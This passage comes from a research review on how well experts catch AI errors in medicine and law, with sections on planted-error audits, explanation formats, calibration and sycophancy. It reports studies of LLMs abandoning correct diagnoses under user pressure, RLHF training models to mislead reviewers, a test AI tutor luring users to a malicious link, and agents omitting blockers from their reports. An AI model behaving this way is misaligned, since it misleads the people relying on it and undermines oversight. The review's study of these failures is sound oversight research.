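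The prevalence effect is another reason to expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of machine errors in hospitals than in experiments with many planted errors. But a more accurate machine is not necessarily more dangerous. The table below gives hypothetical results for 1,000 cases.

| Machine errors | Catch rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 20 |
| 25 | 40% | 15 |
| 25 | 12% | 22 |
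| 10 | 0% | 10 |

Halving the machine's errors makes the final result worse only if reviewers catch a much smaller share of them, as in the third row. If the machine's errors fall from 50 to 10, fewer get through than before even if the reviewer catches none of them. The danger is greater when an institution moves a system to a harder group of patients, where it makes more errors, while reviewers are still used to finding almost none.

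Nobody knows how quickly reviewers adjust to a machine's error rate. Beck and colleagues showed some participants three correct figures first and others three wrong ones, and found no clear difference in how well the two groups judged the next seven. A professional who sees thousands of correct outputs has far more reason to start checking less carefully than these participants did.

### Planting known errors

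An institution can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The software records hits and misses, and a screener who spots a fake weapon is told it was a test. The fake weapons also mean that screeners see apparent threats more often, which may help keep them alert.

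A hospital could test whether a radiologist catches AI errors by adding old cases with established diagnoses to the radiologist's queue, some of them with a wrong AI finding. Others would need correct AI findings, to measure how often the radiologist wrongly overrides them. The hospital must also keep the planted errors out of real patients' records.

Measuring the catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If reviewers catch about 60%, the hospital needs roughly 90 planted errors to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points. If it keeps errors rare by planting one in every 200 cases, that will take more than 18,000 cases. A busy department could manage this by pooling results from all its reviewers, but it could not measure each radiologist's rate this way in a reasonable time. Planting errors more often would be faster but would make reviewers more vigilant than usual.

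Errors planted to test reviewers must resemble the machine's real errors, or the results will be misleading. A law firm that plants only invented citations learns little about whether its lawyers notice when the machine misrepresents a real case. Planting errors also can't measure how often reviewers catch kinds of mistakes nobody has thought of, so institutions still need to investigate the errors that patients, opposing lawyers or later tests reveal.

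### Errors that expert and machine share

Even a diligent reviewer will find it hard to catch an error they would have made themselves. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that before adopting an LLM, hospitals measure how often it makes the same errors as their clinicians. Clinicians first record their own diagnosis and plan for each case. The hospital then runs the LLM on the same information and marks both answers against a standard chosen in advance. The paper gives a hypothetical example with 1,000 cases.

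| | LLM right | LLM wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| **Total** | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

If clinicians' errors were independent of the LLM's, both would be wrong in about seven cases (9.5% of 75). They are both wrong in 15, about twice as many. Clinicians would have avoided the other 60 of the LLM's 75 errors on their own, so they should be able to catch up to 80% of its errors without any new insight. An equally accurate LLM could share 55 of its 75 errors with clinicians, who could then catch only 20 this way.

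Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject an LLM if the errors it shares with clinicians exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. They calculate that, at the error rates in their example, even an LLM whose errors were completely independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of those with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the right answer in so many cases.

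The ratio can also make a better LLM look worse. An LLM that makes only ten errors in 1,000 cases and shares five of them with the clinicians fails the test badly, because chance would predict about one shared error. But it shares ten fewer errors with the clinicians than the LLM in the earlier example, and makes far fewer mistakes of its own. A hospital should consider the number of shared errors and the harm they do as well as the ratio.

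Human and AI errors are likely to overlap somewhat, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), who tested 27 independently written versions of a program a million times each. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have by chance. Amoei and colleagues also cite evidence that breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists tend to be difficult for AI. But clinicians and LLMs can make usefully different mistakes, as they did on Zöller and colleagues' written cases.

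Errors that were independent can become shared once the clinician and the LLM see each other's answers. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a trial by Everett and colleagues. The LLM repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. Amoei and colleagues therefore recommend a second audit in which clinicians use the LLM as they would at work.

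An audit can also go wrong because its reference labels are incorrect. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people labelled medical images with and without AI. When the researchers marked the answers against the dataset's original labels, AI appeared to raise accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. When they used an independent radiologist standard for the 27 unambiguous cases, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, about half the improvement. A hospital's audit that relied on a wrong label would record a shared error when the clinician and the LLM were both right, making a useful reviewer look redundant.

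## Whether workflow, interface and training make reviewers catch more

Many human-computer interaction researchers blame disappointing results on the design of the tools. Designers can make checking quicker if reviewers approve errors because it takes too long, and can show the AI's answer later if seeing it early stops people thinking for themselves. On this view, low catch rates mostly reflect bad tools, and institutions should improve the tools before concluding that experts can't supervise machines.

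The best evidence for this view comes from two trials that used the same written cases. In the first, in late 2023, doctors who could use GPT-4 did far worse than GPT-4 alone and little better than doctors without it. In the second, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), other doctors used a version of GPT-4 that had been given detailed instructions on how to work with them. These doctors averaged 82% or 85%, depending on the procedure, while doctors with only conventional resources such as reference works and search engines averaged 75%. GPT-4 alone did slightly worse than in the first trial, so a stronger model does not explain the improvement. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), a study of an AI that made suggestions while doctors questioned patients, likewise concludes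 that the AI's value may depend on how well its suggestions fit into a doctor's reasoning.

Researchers have tested few of the possible remedies on professionals. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants making decisions.

| Factor | Studies | Main results |
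|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' expertise | 34 | Performance rose by similar amounts in nine studies, more for non-experts in six and more for experts in two |
| Explanations of the AI's advice | 19 | Performance improved in five studies, did not change in six and got worse in two |
| Attitudes to AI beforehand | 11 | Attitudes predicted how often clinicians accepted advice in ten |
| Showing how certain the AI is | 2 | Diagnosis improved in one, but got worse when the AI appeared highly certain |
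| Whether the AI or the clinician answers first | 1 | Performance was better when the AI answered first |
| Feedback to clinicians on their performance | 0 | – |

Wrong advice reduced performance in nine of the ten studies that tested its effect. This is a good reason to improve the AI, but it gives designers little guidance on helping people catch its errors. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics, so most evidence for the remedies comes from written cases, simulations or experiments with the public.

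### Who answers first

Everett and colleagues tested two procedures on 70 American doctors, who had an hour for up to six cases. Some doctors saw GPT-4's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. Others answered first, pasted their answers into the system with the case, and then kept or revised them. GPT-4 could also summarise where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis, and doctors could discuss the case with it.

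| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor answers first, then sees the AI's answer | 82% |
| Doctor sees the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the procedures could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient's care.

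The doctors who answered first scored 75% before they saw GPT-4's answer. Some of their later improvement may have come from taking a second look at the case. The doctors who saw the AI's answer first were a separate group, so their higher score is better evidence that the system helped.

It is less clear which part of the design helped. The summary of agreements and disagreements was optional for doctors who saw the AI's answer first, yet they did at least as well as the others. A simpler explanation is that a researcher showed everyone how to paste the whole case into the system. The doctors in 2023 didn't get this instruction and may have asked GPT-4 narrower questions. They also had less experience with generative AI, which 32% of them had never used, compared with 8% in the later trial.

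The trial is also weak evidence about whether doctors catch AI errors. The researchers did not plant any errors, and doctors could score well by deferring to an AI that was usually right. Seeing its answer first may have helped because it made them defer more. Doctors did not score higher on average than GPT-4 alone under either procedure. Among doctors who answered first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw GPT-4's answer and fell in 12.

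Letting the doctor answer first can also bias the AI's advice, because GPT-4 tended to repeat diagnoses it had been given, even when instructed to disregard them. A hospital could prevent this by having the software analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means interrupting quick, intuitive decisions so that people think more carefully. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or pause to reconsider a diagnosis.

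*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 American adults recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. In the forcing versions, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to request it. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient.

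| | No AI | AI, ordinary versions | AI, forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answer, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's suggestion, meals where it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong. But people without AI did much better on the same meals, so forcing recovered only about half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong advice. It made almost no difference to overall accuracy, because people rejected more bad advice but also made less use of good advice. Judging from the figures, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% in the ordinary versions to 67% in the forcing ones. People would have found the right ingredient more often by copying the AI every time.

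Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). Average ratings for trust and preference did not differ significantly between the two. However, people who liked or trusted the version they used tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chooses software based on doctors' preferences could therefore end up with the version that encourages more over-reliance.

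Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait would add 50 minutes to every 100 cases, which few radiologists could spare. Making doctors answer first could take even longer, and a doctor in a hurry might enter any answer just to see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues paid people $2.50 for a 15-minute task, so their experiment cannot show whether professionals would tolerate the delays for months.

### Explanations that persuade

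Designers have often hoped that people would notice an AI's mistakes if it explained its reasoning. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 people, who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

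People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing just the AI's answer and its confidence level. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by human experts did no better.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining only the AI's preferred answer when it was confident, and adding reasons for an alternative when it was not. People then agreed less often with its uncertain answers, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to work out the right answer themselves when they doubted the AI's, and they had no special help spotting its high-confidence errors.

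Explanations have also failed to protect clinicians from a biased system. In an experiment reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 572 clinicians to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure, using chest X-rays and other information. Some saw predictions from an ordinary AI and others from a systematically biased one, with or without an image showing what had influenced the prediction.

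| | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Ordinary AI | 75.9% |
| Ordinary AI with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with explanations | 63.9% |

The 2.2-point improvement from explaining the biased AI's predictions was not statistically significant. Even if the improvement was real, the explanations recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased AI. Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that an AI could be systematically biased, so some may not have understood what a strange explanation meant. But knowing this might not have been enough, because they would still have had to recognise the bias in an individual case.

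The mixed results in the review by Jackson and colleagues fit this pattern. Explanations reduced clinicians' trust in wrong advice in some studies but made wrong advice more harmful in three others.

### Explanations that make checking easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason for these mixed results. It argues that explanations help people make decisions only if they make the AI's answer easier to verify. For example, if an AI says that a maze has a way out, drawing the route lets a person check the answer without solving the maze. But if an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend, highlighting the facts it used shows how it reached the prediction, not whether the prediction is right.

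Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In all five where it did, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Only three of the other 24 showed this benefit, and people in those studies also got it without the explanations. The kind of task could explain much of this difference. The successful explanations were for mazes and questions with answers that people could check, while many of the others were for predictions about income, crime or prices. Fok and Weld also decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification.

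Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five maze experiments with a total of 731 people. They argue that people over-rely on AI partly because checking seems to take more effort than it is worth. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the mazes were hard but not when they were easy, because following a suggested route through a hard maze took much less effort than finding one. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow.

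People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right. The bonus Beck and colleagues offered may have had no effect because only the top 10% could earn it, so most people had little to gain from extra effort.

These findings make it easier to predict which explanations will help experts. The quotations in the Los Angeles court assistant let reviewers check a claim against the filing. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows where the AI found something suspicious, but the radiologist still has to interpret that part of the image.

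### Warning signals

Another remedy is to tell reviewers which answers need checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians who had training in AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating and the light came from averaging the judgements of three LLMs from different model families.

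Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14-point difference between flawed and error-free advice in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. Physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so this trial cannot separate their effects. It also did not test how accurate the LLMs' combined answers would have been without a physician.

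Planted errors are probably easier for other LLMs to detect than ChatGPT's own, because the researchers inserted them and the other LLMs had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. When an LLM makes an error naturally, other LLMs may share it, as they did in the study by Zöller and colleagues, and the light could then be green despite the error.

Showing doctors a green light on an LLM's error may be worse than showing them no signal. Suppose that doctors catch 40% of the LLM's errors without a signal, and that with a traffic light they catch 70% of the errors marked red but only 10% of those marked green.

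| Errors with a red light | Errors with a green light | Caught under red | Caught under green | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 56 | 2 | 58 |
| 50 | 50 | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| 30 | 70 | 21 | 7 | 28 |

In this example, the light helps only if it turns red for more than half of the errors. It would do further harm if it also turned red for correct recommendations and led doctors to change them.

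The catch rates in the example are hypothetical, but there is some evidence that reassuring signals make people less careful. Jackson and colleagues found two studies of certainty displays. In one, clinicians made better diagnoses overall when they were shown how certain the AI was, but they did worse when it appeared highly certain. Hospitals should therefore test a warning signal on errors the LLM has actually made, and report results separately for errors the signal missed.

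### Training

Advocates of training can cite a trial of 58 physicians in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025). All of them had training in how to use LLMs and in the limitations of LLMs. Those who could then consult an LLM scored an average of 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those who had only conventional resources. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

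This improvement is far larger than the one in the 2023 American trial, where doctors received no training. But both groups had the training, so the improvement measures the benefit of having an LLM, not of being trained to use one. Without an LLM, the Pakistani physicians also scored much lower than the American doctors did, so they had more room to improve. Even with training, physicians who could use the LLM scored 11.5 points lower than the LLM did alone.

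To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to give every physician an LLM and train only some of them. Some of the LLM's advice would also have to be wrong, because a course could raise scores just by encouraging physicians to use the LLM more. Skitka did something similar with students in a simple flight simulator and found that teaching them about automation errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

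Jackson and colleagues found little sign that general knowledge of AI helps clinicians. One study found that it made no difference to their performance, and another found that it made them perform worse. These results may apply more to general courses than to practice with a particular system. A radiologist who has seen 50 of a system's typical mistakes may know better where to look for errors than one who has learned how neural networks work.

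### Feedback

People could also learn when to trust an AI by finding out whether its answers were right, but most experiments give them no chance to. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the studies from the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. A typical study had one session with 30 tasks, no practice and no feedback. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

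They then compared how far teams outperformed, or fell short of, the better of the human and the AI. A positive *g* means the team did better.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies with AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, meaning the values that are plausible given the data and the statistical model. Berger, Burton and colleagues found that feedback made the clearest difference when people also had explanations, and found no clear evidence that it made a difference without them. They suggest that explanations become useful when people can learn which ones go with right answers.

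None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so another difference between them could explain the gap. For instance, researchers may find it easier to give feedback on tasks that people are good at. The direction of the result stayed the same when Berger, Burton and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies, one at a time. But the positive estimate for feedback with explanations comes from only 24 measured effects, and the true effect could be zero.

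Useful feedback is also harder to provide at work. A radiologist who recalls a woman for further tests can soon learn whether she has cancer, but a missed cancer may take years to appear, and another hospital may diagnose it.

Seeing whether patients recover can also mislead, as it misled the doctors in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues. Hospitals that plant old cases to test their reviewers could give clearer feedback by revealing the answer after each one. Researchers could test this by giving feedback to half of the clinicians and comparing both groups on later cases without feedback.

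### Splitting the task

Systems that learn to defer give a whole case to either a person or the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested dividing each question between them instead. GPT-5-mini, an LLM from OpenAI, broke the question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, passed the rest to a person and then combined the answers. Other participants saw the model's two most likely answers to the whole question, with brief explanations, and decided for themselves.

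The researchers tested both methods on questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The table gives participants' accuracy on 122 of them.

| | Questions GPT-5-mini got right | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People shown two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that showing people an LLM's answers leads to over-reliance. When GPT-5-mini was wrong, 61% of participants still adopted its suggestion. Those who adopted it were right less often than those who rejected it (22.0% versus 28.9%). But people shown suggestions did no worse overall on these questions than people without help, and they benefited much less than when GPT-5-mini was right.

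Splitting the question avoided this imbalance but did not significantly improve accuracy in either column. Across all 122 questions, accuracy works out at about 26% with splitting, 28% without help and 38% with suggested answers. The participants were members of the public, and experts might have answered the difficult parts better.

The method also depends on the AI's confidence reliably indicating where it needs help. In a separate test with 952 questions, Xu and colleagues used confidence to decide whether to accept a person's answer or GPT-5-mini's. People were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on 85 questions, but the system chose the person's answer on only nine of these. Accuracy rose from 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone to 69.3%. It would have been 77.8% if the system had chosen the correct answer whenever either of them gave it.

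Splitting worked best when a question consisted of separate facts that people could look up. It failed on every question about whether an AI was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten questions about topics such as weeds and ground cover, so the people checking it were never asked about the tutor's behaviour.

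## How the assistant's own wording and conduct change the expert's judgement

An LLM writes its own advice, so its wording affects the expert's judgement, as do the screen layout and the timing. Older decision support usually displayed a score or marked a spot on a scan, and a doctor who doubted it had to look at the patient again. With an LLM, the doctor can ask for its reasons instead, and it will give an argument and reply to each objection.

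Fluent wording can make an answer easier to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. People judge a colleague's advice partly by its delivery, since someone who knows little about a disease tends to hesitate or stay vague. An LLM can write as fluently about an invented fact as about a real one, so experts don't get that clue.

### Explaining a diagnosis in different ways

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of an explanation affects doctors' accuracy. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, typing in the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. A control group of 24 had no AI advice. The others saw GPT-4's advice, with any mistakes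 left in, in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Gain over no advice, in percentage points | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | about 28% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 30 | 65% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | about 78% |
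| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | about 30% |

Radiologists did clearly better than with no advice only when GPT-4 explained its reasoning step by step. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that these explanations helped radiologists recognise and correct GPT-4's errors. But radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation followed wrong advice just as rarely. And when GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its step-by-step explanation contained a mistake, radiologists still accepted the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the explanation was sound. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, they should have accepted the diagnosis less often when the explanation contained a mistake.

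Part of the advantage arose because GPT-4 was right more often when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether its diagnoses and explanations were correct, radiologists' odds of answering correctly were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with little or no explanation. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists with AI advice scored about 90% or more on those cases, so GPT-4 was probably right in most of them, and they provide little evidence about whether radiologists catch its errors.

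The list of five diagnoses was the most misleading format. Radiologists usually adopted the first diagnosis even when it was wrong, although doctors are taught to consider alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. The right diagnosis was missing from the list in four of the 20 cases.

Radiologists in all three groups found the advice about equally helpful, so asking them would not have shown a hospital which format was best. GPT-4 alone did better than every group. The study used a version from early 2024, and a list of five diagnoses may do less harm if a newer model puts the right one first more often.

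An LLM's explanation can also misrepresent how the model reached its answer, according to evidence cited by Spitzer and colleagues. A radiologist can check whether the explanation fits the scan, but this does not show whether the model relied on that reasoning.

### Calibration and the confidence readers perceive

A source is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration alone doesn't tell a reviewer which answers to check. If an LLM gets 70 of 100 questions right and reports 70% confidence in every answer, it is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the reviewer find the 30 wrong answers.

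| | Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First LLM | 70% | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Second LLM, confident answers | 90% | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Second LLM, doubtful answers | 40% | 40 | 16 | 24 |

Both LLMs are perfectly calibrated, but the second has better discrimination, meaning that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A reviewer who checks only the second LLM's 40 doubtful answers will see 24 of its 30 errors, while the first LLM gives the reviewer no idea where its errors are.

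In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared LLMs' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. They measured an LLM's confidence using the probabilities it calculates for each possible answer, which users normally never see. They then showed members of the public the LLM's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

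They measured calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × (gap between average confidence and share right)

If an LLM gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right, its calibration error is ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10 percentage points. Readers' calibration error was much larger than the models' own. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the LLMs' accuracy. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the LLMs had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Readers couldn't have known this, and some of their overconfidence may reflect reasonable expectations from ordinary use of LLMs.

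That excuse doesn't apply to discrimination, which the table measures as how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's internal confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Readers' confidence | 59% | 60% | 59% |

The models' internal probabilities therefore held useful information about which answers to doubt, and very little of it reached the reader.

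In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the LLMs write explanations that varied in length and in stated certainty ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure"). Readers were more confident in an answer when the explanation expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although long explanations made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a single sentence giving the answer and the stated certainty.

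The researchers then picked out the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers of these responses were better at judging which answers were right, but their own answers were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people chose a different answer from the LLM's, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of the same questions. Experts know more and might be able to use the same warning to correct doubtful answers, but this experiment cannot show that they would.

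### What people do with "I'm not sure"

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases.

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The published percentages are all multiples of four, so each probably comes from only about 25 responses, and the order of the middle phrases may be partly chance. The difference between the extremes is far too large to be chance, and it shows how hedging can lead people to discard correct answers. If an LLM is right in 60% of the cases where it expresses doubt, people who reject nearly all of those answers will discard more right ones than wrong ones.

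Expressions of doubt can still help overall. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional LLM-based search engine. When the answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less and were more accurate. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The participants were again members of the public, and a doctor may pay more attention to which part of a diagnosis is uncertain than to a general expression of doubt at the start.

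### Assistants that agree with the expert

Sycophancy is an LLM's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. When an expert asks for a second opinion on a diagnosis, a sycophantic LLM tends to restate the expert's own opinion instead of assessing the case independently.

Suppose a doctor is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, an LLM working alone is right in 90, and their errors are independent. The second column below shows what happens if the LLM adopts the doctor's answer in half the cases where it would otherwise disagree.

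| | Independent LLM | Sycophantic LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's 20 errors that it challenges | 18 | 9 |
| Cases where it agrees with the doctor | 74 | 87 |
| Doctor is right when it agrees | 97% | 87% |

The sycophantic LLM misses half of the errors it could have caught, so its agreement is much weaker evidence that the doctor is right. A doctor who has learned to treat agreement as near-certain confirmation would now be wrong in about one in eight of the cases where the LLM agrees.

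Some recent tests measure how easily LLMs abandon a right answer. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) takes cases in which a model's first diagnosis is correct, then sends it a series of messages suggesting a wrong one. Its standard is strict. The model fails if it gives a wrong diagnosis at any point, so a longer conversation gives it more chances to fail. The test also leaves out cases where the model starts out wrong and the user is right, so a model that never changed its diagnosis would get a perfect score even though it would be useless in a discussion.

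In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), nine LLMs diagnosed cases while talking to another LLM that played a patient with a mistaken belief. In one example, the model Gemma 3 first gave the right diagnosis, then replaced it within one turn with "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had invented.

Users who press biased views seem to reduce a model's accuracy more than conversation itself does. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 medical exam cases. Their accuracy in an ordinary conversation was within six percentage points of their accuracy when they answered at once, but it fell markedly when simulated patients pressed biased views. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, tested five models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on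 200 dental cases. With neutral prompts, the models were right in only 53.5% to 65.0% of cases, so they would be doubtful advisers even without sycophancy.

Experts may get more of this agreement than laypeople do. In the conversations tested in *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), the odds of sycophancy were 2.62 times as high for physicians as for laypeople. At that ratio, an LLM that gave in to laypeople 5% of the time would give in to physicians about 12% of the time. The odds were 2.19 times as high for medical students but only 1.23 times as high for nurses.

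An LLM can reasonably defer somewhat to a physician, because a physician's opinion is better evidence than a layperson's. But a physician who wants a check has already taken their own opinion into account. If the LLM also gives it weight, and the physician then treats the LLM's answer as independent, the physician counts that opinion twice, much as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues counted the X-ray twice.

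*Why LLMs Give In* also found that sycophancy varied more between medical questions than between models. Grounding, which generally means giving an LLM reference material to base its answer on, reduced sycophancy. A hospital should therefore test an assistant on the questions its own doctors ask, because a model's overall sycophancy rate could hide a high rate on some of those questions.

All of these tests used scripted or simulated users. They show how LLMs respond to pressure, but not how often real doctors apply it or whether doctors accept the LLM's agreement. Having the LLM analyse the case before it sees the doctor's diagnosis would help, but the doctor's description of the case may still reveal what they suspect.

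### Training on human approval

Sycophancy and persuasive errors can both come from how developers train LLMs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then train the LLM to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If the people giving feedback can't always tell whether an answer is right, the training also rewards answers that only look right.

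*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that RLHF made models more convincing but no better at their tasks. People had a few minutes to decide whether each answer to a question about a long passage or a programming problem was correct. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead, but after RLHF the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs.

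The researchers also tried rewarding only correct answers, which is possible when a program either passes its tests or fails them. The models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the explanations were often unconvincing and people marked the answers "unsure". Reviewers need answers that are correct and easy to recognise as correct, and training a model for accuracy does not automatically achieve the second.

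These were 2024 models, and the reviewers worked under time pressure. A lawyer with an hour and a legal database might have caught more. But the incentive remains wherever developers train on people's approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 1,604 people who discussed personal conflicts with an AI or read its advice about them. People rated sycophantic responses higher in quality, trusted them more and were more willing to use the AI again. Professionals may value correction more than people in a quarrel do, but a company that relies on user ratings would have to check whether its professional users do.

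### Obstacles that the assistant leaves out

Reviewers can only check what they see. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI agent to summarise 20 contracts and one file won't open. If the agent summarises the other 19 without mentioning the failure, the lawyer can compare every sentence with its source and find nothing wrong, even though the missing contract may contain the most important clause.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. Additional instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, discusses the problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

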